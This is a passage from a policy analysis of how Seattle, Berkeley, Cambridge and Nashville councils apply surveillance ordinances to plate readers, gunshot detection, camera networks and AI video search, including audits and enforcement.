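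Splitting the plan probably made the refusal easier, because members could vote against the cameras without also voting against $15 million and a rescue vehicle. The city lost little by rejecting the cameras. Without an approved agreement, the partnership could still receive the state money and potentially spend it on other things the state allowed.

The council went on to approve restrictions on drones in September 2026, according to Akers, in *Council OKs Vanderbilt Innovation District, Drone Restrictions*.

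### Berkeley

Berkeley's police proposed a single agreement with Flock Safety that would combine plate readers, street cameras, drones, investigative software and a system for community video streams. They already had 52 of the company's plate readers. The council had also approved a move to Flock's solar-powered street cameras in March 2025 and accepted the acquisition report on them that July, according to a staff report from the City of Berkeley (2026).

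They argued that Flock was the only vendor that met all their criteria, and that a single system would keep data more secure than one built from several companies' products. The city planned to buy through a purchasing cooperative, which satisfied its rules on competition. Opponents objected to Flock in particular. The city's Peace and Justice Commission, an advisory body, voted on March 9 to ask the council to cancel the existing contracts as well. City of Berkeley's *Social Justice Implications of contracts with the Immigration Data Broker, Flock Safety* (2026) cites Flock's "repeated sharing" of data with immigration authorities as the reason.

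The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) had narrower concerns. In March it was considering a draft letter to the council proposing changes to the drone policy, and a staff memo on the fixed camera policy. The same packet included a draft letter of "urgent concern" that the police had revised a use-of-force policy on their own after the council had approved it. That letter was not about cameras, but a surveillance use policy would also do little to limit the police if they could rewrite it after the vote.

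Councilmember Cecilia Lunaparra proposed approving the use policies for drones and fixed cameras but rejecting every contract with the vendor, Flock. Her proposal, published by the City of Berkeley (2026), would also have sent the documents on community video streams to a committee to address the board's concerns.

The package probably had the five votes it needed when it first came up on March 24, but public comment ran past midnight and the council put off the decision (Gokhale, 2026, *Berkeley City Council delays vote whether to expand Flock Safety surveillance system*). When the council met again on May 7, it heard 156 speakers. Brent Blackaby, one of the likely five, had written a stronger version of the full Flock agreement in March, but in May he moved to put most of it aside. He said he wanted to "build the public trust" and had heard "real skepticism" about the company (The Berkeley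 Scanner, 2026, *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed*).

Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026) records what became of each part:

| Part of the package | Proposed Flock contract, initial term | Decision on May 7, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plate readers | Two years, up to $330,000 | Extended for 12 months, up to $200,000 |
| Fixed cameras | Four years, up to $310,000 | Amended use policy approved, no contract |
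| Drones | Three years, up to $750,000 | Amended use policy approved, no contract |
| Investigative software | One year, up to $75,000 | No contract |
| Community video streams | No separate amount | Report and use policy sent to committee |

The council voted 5–4 to approve the plate reader extension, along with an instruction to seek competing bids for the other technologies in consultation with the Police Accountability Board. In a separate 8–1 vote, it approved the amended policies, the referral to committee and the decision not to sign the full agreement. It took no action on the Peace and Justice Commission's request to cancel the contracts.

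Some members who disagreed about Flock agreed on changes to the drone policy. Shoshana O'Keefe, who supported the full agreement, proposed amendments to that policy. They failed 4–5, with two supporters of the Flock package and two opponents voting in favor.

The council added several conditions. If violence breaks out at a large gathering, police may send a drone only when they have probable cause of a felony and there is an active threat of serious injury. At least 30 days before the extension ends in mid-2027, the council must receive a review of whether the plate readers work and whether the police have followed the rules. Members also asked the city manager to explore a penalty of $290,000 for each violation by Flock, and to draft an amendment to the surveillance ordinance adding a termination clause for vendors who break the rules. Flock still has to agree to the penalty, and the council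 has to pass the amendment.

### Cambridge

Cambridge's council has been more willing than the others to interfere with technology already in use. It asked the police in October 2025 to switch off their plate readers, and the following spring it took up ShotSpotter, which the city had used for more than a decade.

Ayah Al-Zubi, who chairs the public safety committee, proposed ending the system after a hearing on April 29. The microphones were the main worry. Cambridge Day (2026) quoted a critic who said that prosecutors had introduced recorded conversations in court, including some recorded before any shots were fired, and that the system might violate the state's wiretapping law. Councillors also feared that the recordings could reach federal immigration authorities, which are in the same department as the agency that funded the system. Cambridge Day reported that some residents had told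 the council through intermediaries that a member of their household could face deportation.

The Cambridge council voted 5–2 in May to end its use of ShotSpotter within 90 days. Cathie Zusy and Vice Mayor Burhan Azeem voted "present", which counts as abstaining. A shooting on Memorial Drive a few weeks earlier had strengthened the case for keeping the system. According to GBH (2026), supporters stressed that the sensors alert police within seconds, even when nobody calls 911. Former mayor Anthony Galluccio wrote to the council, asking it to "control the use of technology but not eliminate it".

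On August 3, before the deadline for removing the sensors, the council voted 6–3 to bring the system back temporarily and set up a panel of residents to advise on its future (Burrell 2026, *Cambridge city council reverses course, brings back controversial gunfire detection technology*). Only four of the nine members had voted "no" or "present" in May, so at least two of the five who had voted to end ShotSpotter must have voted to restore it.

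The panel became a "civic assembly" of 40 residents, whom the city chose by lottery in October. The Harvard Crimson described the assembly as a response to complaints that the council had not listened to residents while it wavered. Metcalf (2026) reports in *Cambridge launches first civic assembly to weigh ShotSpotter, surveillance technology* that ShotSpotter stays on while the assembly works. Members have also debated a proposal for more security cameras in public parks.

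By late November the assembly had held three of its planned meetings and was discussing what limits it might want on gunshot detection and cameras (Petersen, 2026, *In third meeting, surveillance tech civic assembly talks preferences*). Its recommendations will go to the council, which will then have to decide about ShotSpotter for the third time in about a year. Because its members were chosen at random, the assembly is less likely than a public hearing to represent only people who already feel strongly. It also gives Cambridge, at least for this decision, the outside advisory body its ordinance lacks.

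### What seems to explain the votes

The table lists the main decisions in order, leaving out Nashville's votes on Fusus.

| Date | City | Decision | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 | Nashville | Replaced plate reader ban, with a trial required | 22–14 |
| December 2022 | Nashville | Moved plate readers to the next stage | 22–13–1 |
| February 2023 | Seattle | Approved six police technologies, with conditions | Unanimous |
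| August 2023 | Nashville | Approved full use of plate readers | 24–14–1 |
| October 2024 | Seattle | Approved street cameras, with conditions | Passed |
| March and July 2025 | Berkeley | Approved move to Flock street cameras, then accepted report | Passed |
| September 2025 | Seattle | Expanded street cameras | 7–2 |
| October 2025 | Cambridge | Asked police to switch off plate readers | Unanimous |
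| 2026 | Nashville | Rejected downtown cameras | 20–15–3 |
| May 2026 | Berkeley | Extended plate readers; held back other Flock contracts | 5–4 and 8–1 |
| May 2026 | Cambridge | Ended gunshot detection | 5–2–2 |
| August 2026 | Cambridge | Restored gunshot detection temporarily | 6–3 |

Every decision in the table before October 2025 favored the technology. Of the five since then, one refused a technology, two stopped or suspended technology in use, and Berkeley's held back most of a package. Only the August vote in Cambridge favored the technology.

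The legal tests explain little of this. Nashville's council applied the same test when it approved plate readers and when it refused cameras, and Cambridge's law did not change between May and August. Seattle's council has no test and approved everything. That fits the idea that a test matters, but one city is weak evidence. The tests may still influence how members argue. In Berkeley, Mark Humbert hoped for protections that would make "the benefits outweigh the risks", and Igor Tregub wanted a "full evaluation of alternatives". Both phrases closely follow findings that the city's ordinance requires.

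The councils could often reject surveillance technology without a surveillance ordinance. Berkeley's council approved a drone use policy under its ordinance, then stopped the purchase by declining to authorize the contract, a power it would have had anyway. In Seattle, Rinck tried to slow the camera program through the budget. Cambridge's vote on ShotSpotter is the clearest case of a council using its ordinance to stop a technology. The ordinances may have mattered more by giving opponents a published policy to criticize and a public vote to organize around.

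Public opposition mattered most where the votes were close. Seattle's 2025 expansion and Berkeley's Flock package each drew well over 100 objections, including letters and spoken comments. Seattle's bill still passed by a five-vote margin, but in Berkeley one member's change of mind was enough to defeat the full agreement, and he said the public's skepticism had swayed him. The six weeks between Berkeley's two meetings also helped opponents by giving them time to persuade him.

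National politics probably explains the timing. Councilmembers in Berkeley and Cambridge said they feared that federal immigration authorities would get the data, and Berkeley's mayor, Adena Ishii, said she trusted neither Flock nor the current federal administration. But Seattle's leaders heard the same concerns and went ahead. Wilson emphasized that Seattle's cameras come from Axon and that the city has no Flock cameras, but Max Isaacs of the Policing Project told Barnett that the two companies were "both trying to do a similar thing". If distrust of one company drove some of the refusals, a different vendor might win approval for much the same technology.

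Councils also seem more reluctant to remove a technology than to refuse a new one, which makes the first approval the most important. Seattle's council approved all six tools that its police were already using. O'Keefe called keeping Berkeley's plate readers her "bright-line rule", and Blackaby said they had helped in more than 161 cases and contributed to 83 arrests. Cambridge's council removed a long-standing system but reversed its decision within three months.

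A dozen decisions in four cities cannot show how much difference the ordinances made. All four cities lean left and chose to pass these laws, so their councils might have been skeptical of police cameras anyway. The table also overrepresents controversial proposals, because reporters cover those, and leaves out proposals that never reached a vote. Berkeley's police temporarily withdrew their request for cameras and drones in late 2025, and Nashville's council dropped LeoSight and Fivecast before it voted on the downtown cameras. A record of mostly approvals could mean either that an ordinance discouraged many proposals before they reached a vote or that the council treated it as a formality.

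The votes also can't show whether a council decided well. Berkeley's 161 cases and Seattle's 17 homicides are counts of the times police used a system. They don't show how many of those cases officers would have solved without it, which a council would need to know to judge what the city would lose by refusing the system.

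## Exceptions, software upgrades and data from outside the city

Some surveillance never reaches a council vote, even in cities with a surveillance ordinance. Police can use surveillance technology before the council approves it in an emergency and, in Nashville, also in a criminal investigation. A vendor can add features to a system that the council approved years ago. Police can also use cameras and databases that belong to others, which the ordinances only partly cover.

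### Emergencies

All four cities let officials use surveillance technology without a vote when someone is in immediate danger. They differ on what other dangers count and on how soon officials must tell the council.

| City | Who decides | What danger counts | When use must end | When the council learns of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | Any city department | Imminent and serious risk of death or substantial bodily harm | When the risk has passed or the technology no longer reduces it | In an annual usage report |
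| Berkeley | City manager | Imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant property damage | No set point, but longer use needs approval | Within 30 days of the start, unless the information is confidential or privileged |
| Cambridge | Probably the police commissioner or a designee | "Exigent Circumstances", as the ordinance defines them | No set point, but use must be temporary | Within 90 days of the end, unless the city extends the deadline |
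| Nashville | No named official | "Exigent circumstances as defined in case law" | No set point | No report required |

The entry for who decides in Cambridge comes from the April 2018 draft, which the council revised before passing it.

Berkeley's exception also covers property damage, which matters most when nobody is in danger. If a wildfire threatened empty houses, the city manager could borrow a camera drone at once, while a Seattle department would need to point to a risk to people. But the manager could also borrow surveillance equipment for a protest because officials expected vandalism. Berkeley's 2018 ordinance requires the damage to be imminent and significant, but the manager needs only a "good faith belief" that it is. In Seattle, the department must "reasonably" believe that the technology will reduce the risk, so a judge could rule against an official even if the belief was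 sincere.

Seattle has the clearest rule on when emergency use must stop, but its council may not learn of that use until an annual report. Berkeley's council should hear much sooner. If Berkeley's city manager expects to keep using the technology after the emergency, the city has 90 days from the first use to submit an acquisition report and a use policy. The ordinance doesn't say whether officers must stop using the technology in the meantime, so the council could end up voting on a tool that they have already used for months.

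In Cambridge, the 90 days begin only when the emergency ends, so a long emergency delays the report. The city's 2019 use policy also lets any department share surveillance data with the police during an emergency.

Nashville's exception is probably the broadest because it refers to case law. Courts let police search without a warrant in "exigent circumstances," a term they have applied to chases and the imminent destruction of evidence as well as threats to life.

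### Criminal investigations

Nashville's ordinance doesn't apply to surveillance technology that police use temporarily in a criminal investigation if they have reasonable suspicion or a warrant. Reasonable suspicion is more than a hunch but less than the probable cause that a search warrant requires, and no judge has to confirm it.

Nashville probably took the wording from Seattle's 2013 law, which contained an almost identical clause. Seattle's council repealed that clause on July 31, 2017, eight weeks after Nashville's council adopted its own. Seattle's clause did not apply to cameras on drones, a limit that Nashville left out.

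Seattle's current ordinance has no exception for investigations, so the police had to seek council approval for their hidden cameras and GPS trackers. Under that ordinance, an impact report may require officers to have reasonable suspicion before they use an approved tool, whereas in Nashville reasonable suspicion removes the need for approval.

The first amendment listed on the Nashville Metro Council's archive page would have limited Nashville's exception to active investigations "targeting a specific person or persons" and required police to destroy any irrelevant data when the investigation ended. The enacted text has neither condition and does not define "temporary". Police investigating drug sales could therefore put a camera on a street corner for some weeks, record everyone who passed, and keep the footage without violating this ordinance.

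The exception also weakens the city's rules on license plate readers. The 2022 bill prohibited using them for "the general surveillance of any individual" but left the investigation exception in place. In the notes he published before the vote, Mendes concluded that the two provisions together would allow police to track a person under investigation.

Berkeley's ordinance has no general exception for investigations. Cambridge's rule on withholding information about technology used under a warrant mainly affects disclosure. The city's use policy does not say that a warrant replaces the council's approval, but councillors cannot realistically vote on a technology they don't know about.

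### When a software upgrade needs approval

A vendor can change what a camera system does without changing the cameras. EFF (2025) gives Fusus as an example. When Nashville's police began using Fusus in 2022, the company had only a few products, mainly for standardizing video from different makers' cameras. By March 2025 it was promoting "AI on the Edge", which analyzes video as soon as a camera captures it. The company said the system could detect people and objects, combine characteristics to identify individuals, and send alerts about particular behavior.

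A software upgrade that lets officers search old footage by clothing makes existing cameras a practical way to trace people across a city. Without it, an officer looking for someone would have to watch the footage.

Seattle requires an updated impact report for a "material change in surveillance capabilities", but not for routine software updates or replacement hardware. Adding AI search seems like a material change, but the ordinance defines a surveillance capability as the ability to "collect, capture, transmit, or record" data that someone could use for surveillance. A department could therefore argue that its cameras record exactly what they did before and that only the analysis is new.

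Another part of Seattle's ordinance gives the council a better claim. Because the impact report binds the department, the council must pass an ordinance to change the "purpose or manner" of use. If the report describes officers watching video during emergency calls, searching a month of recordings for people by their clothing is a different manner of use. This would be less clear if the report mentioned the search feature or described the permitted uses in general terms.

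Seattle also has a sensible rule for security updates. If a vendor fixes a dangerous software flaw in the same update that adds AI search, the city may install the update immediately, but the police may not use the search until the council approves it. The chief technology officer can allow earlier use if it is "unavoidable". The department must then request approval as soon as possible and tell the council how it has used the feature.

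Berkeley requires approval to use surveillance technology for a new purpose or in a new manner. A vendor could therefore add AI search without a vote, but officers could not start using it unless the existing policy allowed it. Cambridge has a similar rule that also covers new locations. A policy that permits "reviewing footage for investigations" would make either rule much weaker, because AI search is arguably just a faster way to review footage.

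Nashville has no separate rule for new uses, so a city lawyer could argue that an added feature is part of a product the city already has, not "new surveillance technology". The council's 2025 rules for camera networks prohibit facial recognition. EFF objected that software could still pick out individuals by other characteristics, and that it was unclear whether the city could remove the AI features.

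In June 2026 Berkeley's police asked the council to approve a search tool as a separate surveillance technology. The city's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Submissions for Community Video Streams and Investigative Software* (2026) describes software that would search dispatch records, police reports and data from plate readers, cameras and drones in one place. Staff acknowledged that the software would collect nothing from the public. Since Berkeley defines surveillance technology by the collection of information, the police might have argued that they needed no approval.

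The proposed policy would require officers to tie every search to a specific case or incident. If the policy for a data source, such as plate readers, were stricter than the policy for the software, the stricter one would apply, so officers could not use the software to get around limits the council had already set. Officers could treat AI output only as a lead, and would need independent evidence before using it in a decision to charge or detain someone. The city would ask vendors to identify anything their systems could do without a person's authorization.

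One provision could let the system grow considerably by allowing the software to connect to any surveillance technology the council approves in the future. A councilmember voting on a new sensor would therefore also need to consider what police could learn by combining its data with the system's other data.

### Nashville's Fusus case

Fusus can also give police a large camera network that the city doesn't own. Nashville's police signed a $175,000 contract for it in 2022 that never went to the council. The city's code requires a council vote on contracts awarded without competitive bidding if they are worth $250,000 or more. The surveillance ordinance has no such minimum, but Mayor Freddie O'Connell told reporters that officials had missed its requirement because of the contract's value (WPLN, 2024).

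Fusus was new surveillance technology, and it also seems to have needed a vote because the city was paying a private company for the right to use it. The police could not have relied on the investigation exception, because they were using Fusus on an ongoing basis, not temporarily in one case.

MuckRock's *Public Records Request* (2023) shows that the system was publicly known by that April, when someone requested the contract and cited a local television station's report from March 13. The city's Community Review Board learned of the system in August 2023, when the police still had no policy specific to it. O'Connell took office that September and was not briefed on it.

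The council found out about Fusus through an ordinary purchasing rule. In January 2024 the police asked to double the contract to $350,000, which took it over the bidding threshold. The request went to Delishia Porterfield, who chaired the council's budget committee and told the Nashville Scene that she had not heard of Fusus before. Under the surveillance ordinance, the system should have come before the council more than a year earlier.

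O'Connell sent Rosenberg, who had written the ordinance and now worked for the mayor, to get a briefing. He also asked the city's legal director, Wally Dietz, to remove the police's live access to private cameras, keep the price under $250,000 and prevent a similar lapse. On February 5, Dietz told two council committees that the police had "unplugged" Fusus completely.

The full shutdown was temporary. Police would get back a map showing their vehicles and emergency calls, along with video from about 130 city-owned cameras. Private feeds would need a public hearing and a council vote. O'Connell said partially disabling the technology "means the lack of council approval has been cured".

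This is hard to reconcile with the ordinance, which required approval before the police acquired the system and has no procedure for correcting a missed vote. The best argument for O'Connell's position is that without private cameras, Fusus was mainly a dispatch map and might not have counted as surveillance technology. But that argument would not apply to live video from the city's cameras. Later that month, Deputy Police Chief Blair said officers could not yet view even those cameras through the system.

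#### The council's rejection

The Nashville mayor's office returned in the fall with a five-year contract worth $774,900. Businesses and apartment complexes could opt in, but the program did not include single-family doorbell cameras, according to Axios' *Metro Council preview*. The mayor's office said police could open the private video only during an active call for service. In 2026, Berkeley's police proposed a similar limit for live private video.

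O'Connell added more safeguards before the vote. The contract would prohibit facial recognition, prevent the vendor from changing the terms on its own, and give the council a "kill switch" to end the agreement. His administration also proposed ending the contract immediately if state or federal agencies tried to use the video in ways that violated city policy.

Supporters said that the cameras already existed and that their owners could already give footage to the police. Councilmember Bob Nash compared the software to sending a "little virtual man" down a wire to collect the footage. Opponents thought this easy access was dangerous. The Nashville Scene reported that Sandra Sepulveda told the council Fusus would increase scrutiny of renters in apartment complexes where many Latino families live. Olivia Hill, who is transgender, feared that police could use the video to arrest her under state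 law.

In December 2024 the Nashville council voted 20–18 for the Fusus contract, one vote short of the 21 it needed. Axios' *After Fusus loss, O'Connell continues push for police tools* reported that two members were absent. The police also lost the parts of Fusus they had been using to locate and dispatch officers, according to a statement from the Nashville Mayor's Office.

The council's March 2025 rules for any future system ban network cameras at single-family homes, limit those at apartment buildings to parking lots and outdoor common areas, and require police to publish a map of their own cameras. Hill told WPLN she was "against Fusus 1000%" but voted for the rules because she wanted limits in place if a contract ever passed.

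No new contract followed. In April 2025 O'Connell said he had no schedule for one, citing "erosions in the rule of law at the federal level", according to the Nashville Scene. The city's license plate readers went offline when their trial ended in July 2023, and NewsChannel 5 later reported that the council had received no contract for them since approving their full use.

Nashville's council voted in January 2026 on a private group's offer to pay for 15 police cameras. The council's minutes (Nashville Metropolitan Council, 2026) record the offer as a grant to the police department, which is why it needed a vote. If the group had bought its own cameras and given police free access, the council might have had no say. A private network can also analyze its own video and send police only the results, as one in New Orleans did with facial recognition.

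### Plate reader networks and federal searches

A plate reader network lets police in one city search records from another. This helps them find a car that has left town, but a council that approves a few local cameras may also be giving distant agencies access to records of residents' movements.

Santa Cruz, which had eight Flock cameras, was one of several California cities that learned Flock's national network had included their data without officials' knowledge, according to Michigan Public (2026). California law forbids cities from sharing license plate reader data with federal or out-of-state agencies.

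Flock told Santa Cruz that it had turned off its national search tool for California agencies and stopped them from setting up direct sharing with agencies in other states. It had also added filters to block searches that mentioned immigration, Border Patrol or similar terms. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the council ended the contract anyway. The first two changes remove a route to the data. The filters are weaker, because an officer can enter a different reason for the search.

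Fortune (2026) reported in June that Oxnard had suspended its use of Flock's technology after an audit found that the company had enabled a "nationwide query" even though the police had set access to "California only". It also reported that Renton, Washington, had decided to pause its own cameras after a public outcry over immigration enforcement. Flock denied having contracts with any federal immigration agency and said that access depends on the laws where its customer is located. But a federal agent may not need a contract with Flock if a local officer with access is willing to run the search.

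A surveillance ordinance does little to prevent what happened in Oxnard. Berkeley's ordinance requires a vote before the city expands a vendor's permission to share data, but no vote takes place if a vendor changes a setting without permission. Someone has to examine the system to discover the change. The city can then use the contract to make the vendor pay or to end the agreement, which explains why Berkeley's councilmembers wanted a large penalty for violations by Flock.

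Berkeley's June 2026 proposal would also require disclosure within 72 hours when federal agencies receive police data held by a vendor. This would supplement an existing ten-day requirement to report federal immigration agencies' requests for access. The proposed software policy would prohibit searches that help enforce federal civil immigration law or other states' laws against abortion or gender-affirming care. These rules would bind Berkeley's officers and make violations easier to discover, but Berkeley could not use them to recover data that another agency had already copied.

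The Harvard Crimson reported that Cambridge's council voted 6–3 in February 2025 to approve about 15 to 20 fixed plate readers, after nearly 30 residents objected, some because they feared federal access to the data. The vote was especially important because Cambridge's ordinance lets police share surveillance data with outside bodies without further approval. Afterward, councillors could do little to control the sharing except stop the cameras, which they asked the police to do that October.

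The city does have to report such sharing annually, including the recipient, date, type of data and purpose. Since the report is due by March 1 and covers the previous calendar year, the council could learn of a transfer 14 months after it happened. Cambridge's rules for video are stricter about broad searches. The Police Department's *Public Safety Surveillance Cameras* requires requests to specify a date, time period and place, and prohibits requests for "scanning an extended time period".

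In Seattle, a contract that gives an outside body access to the city's technology must include the restrictions in the impact report. Nashville's 2022 plate reader bill, in the version Mendes annotated, required outside police agencies to request data in writing and state their purpose. A city official would check that any results were relevant before sharing them. Mendes noticed that the bill also referred to granting "access", which could mean letting another agency into the system instead of sending it the results of one search.

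The ordinances have less control over data from outside the city. Seattle defines surveillance data as data from technology that the city acquired or directed someone to operate, so another city's license plate records fall outside the definition. A subscription to software for searching those records might still need approval. Berkeley requires a vote on any agreement to use an outside body's surveillance information, which makes it harder for police to get a capability elsewhere after the council has refused to buy it.

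No city can promise to keep its data from every outside agency. Seattle's ordinance lets departments share any data that a court order, subpoena or other law requires, regardless of what the impact report says. Christopher Slobogin, a Vanderbilt law professor who helped draft Nashville's plate reader legislation, told the Nashville Scene that it was "not entirely clear" the city could stop a state or federal subpoena.

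## Reporting, audits and enforcement after approval

A council that approves a license plate reader also approves rules about who may search its records and why. Councilmembers can't watch the searches, so they rely on reports to learn whether officers follow those rules. Seattle, Berkeley and Cambridge call for yearly reports on surveillance technology in general, while Nashville requires reports or audits only for certain cameras.

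| City | Who reports | When | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | Inspector general (police) and city auditor (other departments) | Every year | Use, sharing, data protection, civil liberties, complaints, cost |
| Seattle | Chief technology officer | By September 15 | Whether surveillance burdens some communities more than others |
| Berkeley | City manager | First regular council meeting in November | Use, sharing, complaints, violations, effectiveness, cost |
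| Cambridge | Departments, through the city manager | By March 1 | Technologies used and data shared in the previous calendar year |
| Nashville | Police, for plate readers only | Every three months once in full use | Matches, misreads, stops, searches and arrests |

### Seattle's outside reviewers

Seattle gives the main review to officials who don't use the technology. The city's 2017 ordinance says only that they "should" conduct it each year, but the Seattle Office of Inspector General treats it as a requirement. The 2017 text also covers whether police used a technology under a warrant, which Berkeley's law does not.

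These reviews can take a long time. Seattle's Office of Inspector General published its review of patrol cars' plate readers for 2021 and 2022 on September 29, 2023, according to its *OIG Reports*. If an officer had misused the system in January 2021, the public would have waited more than two and a half years to read about it. The review of the police's use of GPS trackers in 2023 came out 21 months after the council approved them in March of that year.

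The office published no usage reviews between September 2020 and April 2023, partly because the council had not yet approved any police technology when the gap began. In November 2020, the inspector general sent an alert letter about "systemic risks to compliance" with the ordinance.

The office has since become faster, publishing its reviews of 2024 in June and September 2025. That was still too slow for the council's vote on September 9, 2025 to expand the street cameras, because the latest reviews covered 2024 and the council had approved the cameras only in October of that year. The dashboard that the police promised in 2024 could have filled this gap. PubliCola reports that the police have now agreed again to finish it and to clarify their rules on access and search logs.

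Seattle's equity assessment is less independent. The chief technology officer must tell the council whether the ordinance serves the city's racial equity goals and what should change. But the same officer runs the process for deciding which products the ordinance covers, so a critical assessment may mean criticizing the officer's own staff.

### Berkeley's 2025 report

Berkeley's report arrives much sooner. *Annual Surveillance Technology Report for Body Worn Cameras, GPS Trackers*, by city manager Paul Buddenhagen (2025), covers seven technologies for the year ending September 30, 2025. It was on the council's agenda for November 10, about six weeks later. The previous year's report (Buddenhagen, 2024) was dated November 12. Both appear to have met the deadline.

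The table gives the main figures for six of the technologies. The seventh is a set of street images that the city collected in 2020 to map signs, curbs and other infrastructure.

| Technology | Use during the year | Results reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed plate readers | 52 cameras, 49,367 alerts | More than 50 arrests and 40 recovered vehicles since January 2025 |
| Parking plate readers | 2.9 million plate readings | 41,734 citations |
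| Fixed video cameras | Police opened them 56 times for investigations | No figure |
| Body-worn cameras | 67,803 videos | No figure |
| GPS trackers | Four investigations | Arrests in three |
| Drones from other agencies | Five uses | No figure |

A councilmember could learn a lot from the report. The drone entry, for example, lists the date, place and purpose of each flight. But the report doesn't explain some of its numbers. The fixed plate readers produced 48,398 alerts for stolen license plates and only 643 for stolen vehicles. One car passing several cameras could set off many alerts, but so could misread plates or an outdated list. Buddenhagen gave no count of false alerts, which Nashville's plate reader rules would require.

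The report is also inconsistent about who supplied the drones. One passage names the Concord, Oakland and Danville police, but the list of flights names Antioch, San Francisco and Oakland. The first passage may be left over from an earlier year.

The ordinance requires disclosure of total costs, including staff, but the entry for fixed plate readers gives only $179,500 for the first year and $165,000 for each later year. The entry has no figure for the time officers spend checking alerts or auditing the system. A council comparing plate readers with another way of finding stolen cars would need that figure.

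There is even less evidence of effectiveness. The report states that the fixed video cameras "can assist investigators" and are meant to deter crime, but it doesn't count cases solved or crimes prevented. The city then received a request for more information, and in January Buddenhagen (2026) sent the council a supplement on effectiveness in *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Report Update*.

### Searches that mentioned immigration agencies

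The most serious finding in Berkeley's report came from an audit of the fixed plate readers for January through June 2025. Arlo Malmberg, the police department's strategic planning and accountability manager, checked who had searched the records and what reasons they gave. He found no violations by Berkeley officers. Outside agencies gave permitted reasons for 99.81 percent of their searches and mentioned a federal agency's acronym in the other 0.19 percent.

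One search included "ICE", for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and two "unique searches" included "CBP", for Customs and Border Protection. The city's policy forbids sharing plate reader data for federal immigration enforcement. All the searches came from California agencies using a statewide tool, and none specifically targeted Berkeley. Malmberg declined to conclude that the searches broke state law or city policy, because the search terms alone didn't show what an officer was doing. Five other searches mentioned "DHS", which turned out to mean the Desert Hot Springs police.

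His caution was reasonable, but officers can also give a false reason, so the 99.81 percent measures what they wrote more than what they did. The audit also omits the total number of searches, so a reader can't tell how many 0.19 percent represents. If it were only three, outside agencies would have made about 1,600 searches in six months.

The police responded by turning off the statewide tool and blocking agencies outside the Bay Area and Sacramento County. They reported no further searches that mentioned a federal immigration agency. They also began suspending any agency whose stated reason for a search appeared to break the rules, pending an explanation. These steps reduce the number of people who can misuse the data, whether or not they give honest reasons.

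Joshua Cayetano, who chaired Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, objected to what the report left out. In a letter to the council, Cayetano (2025) wrote that the police had discovered the searches in July, before asking the council to approve a contract with Flock for street cameras. They did not mention the searches in their written proposal or at the hearing. The ordinance requires the November report to include violations but sets no earlier deadline for telling the council, even when a related vote is coming.

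The police also refused to name the agencies that made the searches, calling the information part of investigatory records. Berkeley's ordinance requires the annual report to name outside bodies that receive data, unless that information is privileged or confidential. The plate reader entry names none of them and states only that access was limited to California agencies that had signed a letter agreeing to follow state law. Without names, the council can't ask those agencies what happened or check whether the police have ended their access.

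Cayetano had found another omission. According to the report, the city received no complaints about body-worn cameras, but the board knew of two cases in which officers allegedly failed to switch them on. The police chief argued that these cases didn't belong in the report because the complainants had not raised the camera issue themselves. Cayetano replied that the police routinely keep complainants from seeing the footage, so few could know to raise it. He also cited a separate duty to report "potential violations" of a use policy. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on who noticed the problem.

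Cayetano asked the council to require faster notice of possible breaches and to write the new access limits, which at the time were set by the police chief's orders, into the written policies. A draft letter from the board (City of Berkeley, 2026) went further and proposed regular checks of Flock's access logs, with results going directly to the board.

### Reports in Cambridge and Nashville

Cambridge's departments report on their own use of surveillance technology, with no independent author like Seattle's inspector general. When the city posted its second set of reports, City of Cambridge's *City Manager Submits Second Annual Surveillance Reports to the City Council* (2020) directed questions to the manager's office.

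Cambridge's council can end the use of a technology after reviewing a report on it, as it voted to do with ShotSpotter, a power that Seattle's and Berkeley's ordinances don't expressly provide. A report by a department with a stake in the technology can still be useful if councillors question it and can act on the answers.

Nashville's 2017 ordinance has no general reporting requirement, although its preamble calls for "robust transparency, oversight, and accountability measures". The Metro Council rewrote the bill before passage but did not add an annual report or audit. For most technologies, councilmembers have to request information about how the police use them.

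The council passed much stricter rules for plate readers in February 2022. A Nashville Scene columnist, startleseasily (2022), called the bill a "convoluted opus" in *Results of Metro Council's final vote on license plate readers*. In the version Mendes annotated, police must report every three months how many plates the readers matched, how many they misread, and how many matches led to stops, searches or arrests. By March 1 each year, police must also publish data on the race and ethnicity of drivers stopped because of a reader, if the drivers volunteered it. These figures would help a council judge accuracy and fairness.

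The plate reader rules also require an audit at least once a year and a three-year record of who searched the system and why. The "custodian" who writes a department's procedures performs the audit. Mendes thought it unusual for the people who make and carry out a policy to audit themselves. The bill let the district attorney, the public defender and the chair of the civilian oversight board see the police's search records, but only as far as state and federal law allowed.

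Nashville has had little experience with these rules. The Nashville Scene described the city's six-month trial of license plate readers as "mired in controversy" over camera placement and whether police had followed the council's safeguards. NewsChannel 5's *Why does Nashville not have license plate readers* later reported that the city had no permanent readers, so it may have nothing to report for now. According to WPLN, the council's 2025 rules would require quarterly audits of any future network of police and private cameras.

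### Penalties and the right to sue

A report can reveal a violation without giving anyone the power to stop it. Within a department, the usual penalty is discipline. Berkeley's plate reader policy allows punishment up to dismissal for intentional or negligent misuse. Berkeley can't discipline an officer in another city who searches its records, so its police can only cut off that agency's access.

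Under Nashville's plate reader rules, the department must revoke a user's access immediately after a violation, and the user "may face disciplinary action". Mendes pointed out that any employee who broke a work rule could already be disciplined. He thought this clause and a nearby one on retraining meant that the bill in practice offered "the mildest possible remedy".

Seattle and Berkeley also let members of the public go to court, on different terms:

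| Question | Seattle (2017 text) | Berkeley (2018 text) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may sue? | A person whom the city surveilled and injured through a material violation | Any person or entity that gave proper notice |
| Who gets the notice? | City Attorney's Office | City manager, through the city clerk |
| How long must they wait? | At least 90 days | 90 days |
| What may they ask for? | An injunction, a declaration or a writ of mandate | An injunction |
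| Does the city pay legal fees? | No provision | Up to $15,000, in limited cases |

An injunction orders the city to take or stop an action. A declaration states what the law requires, and a writ of mandate orders officials to carry out a legal duty. Neither ordinance provides compensation for people the city watched illegally. Both leave out the ACLU model bill's criminal fine and its ban on using illegally collected data as evidence against a member of the public.

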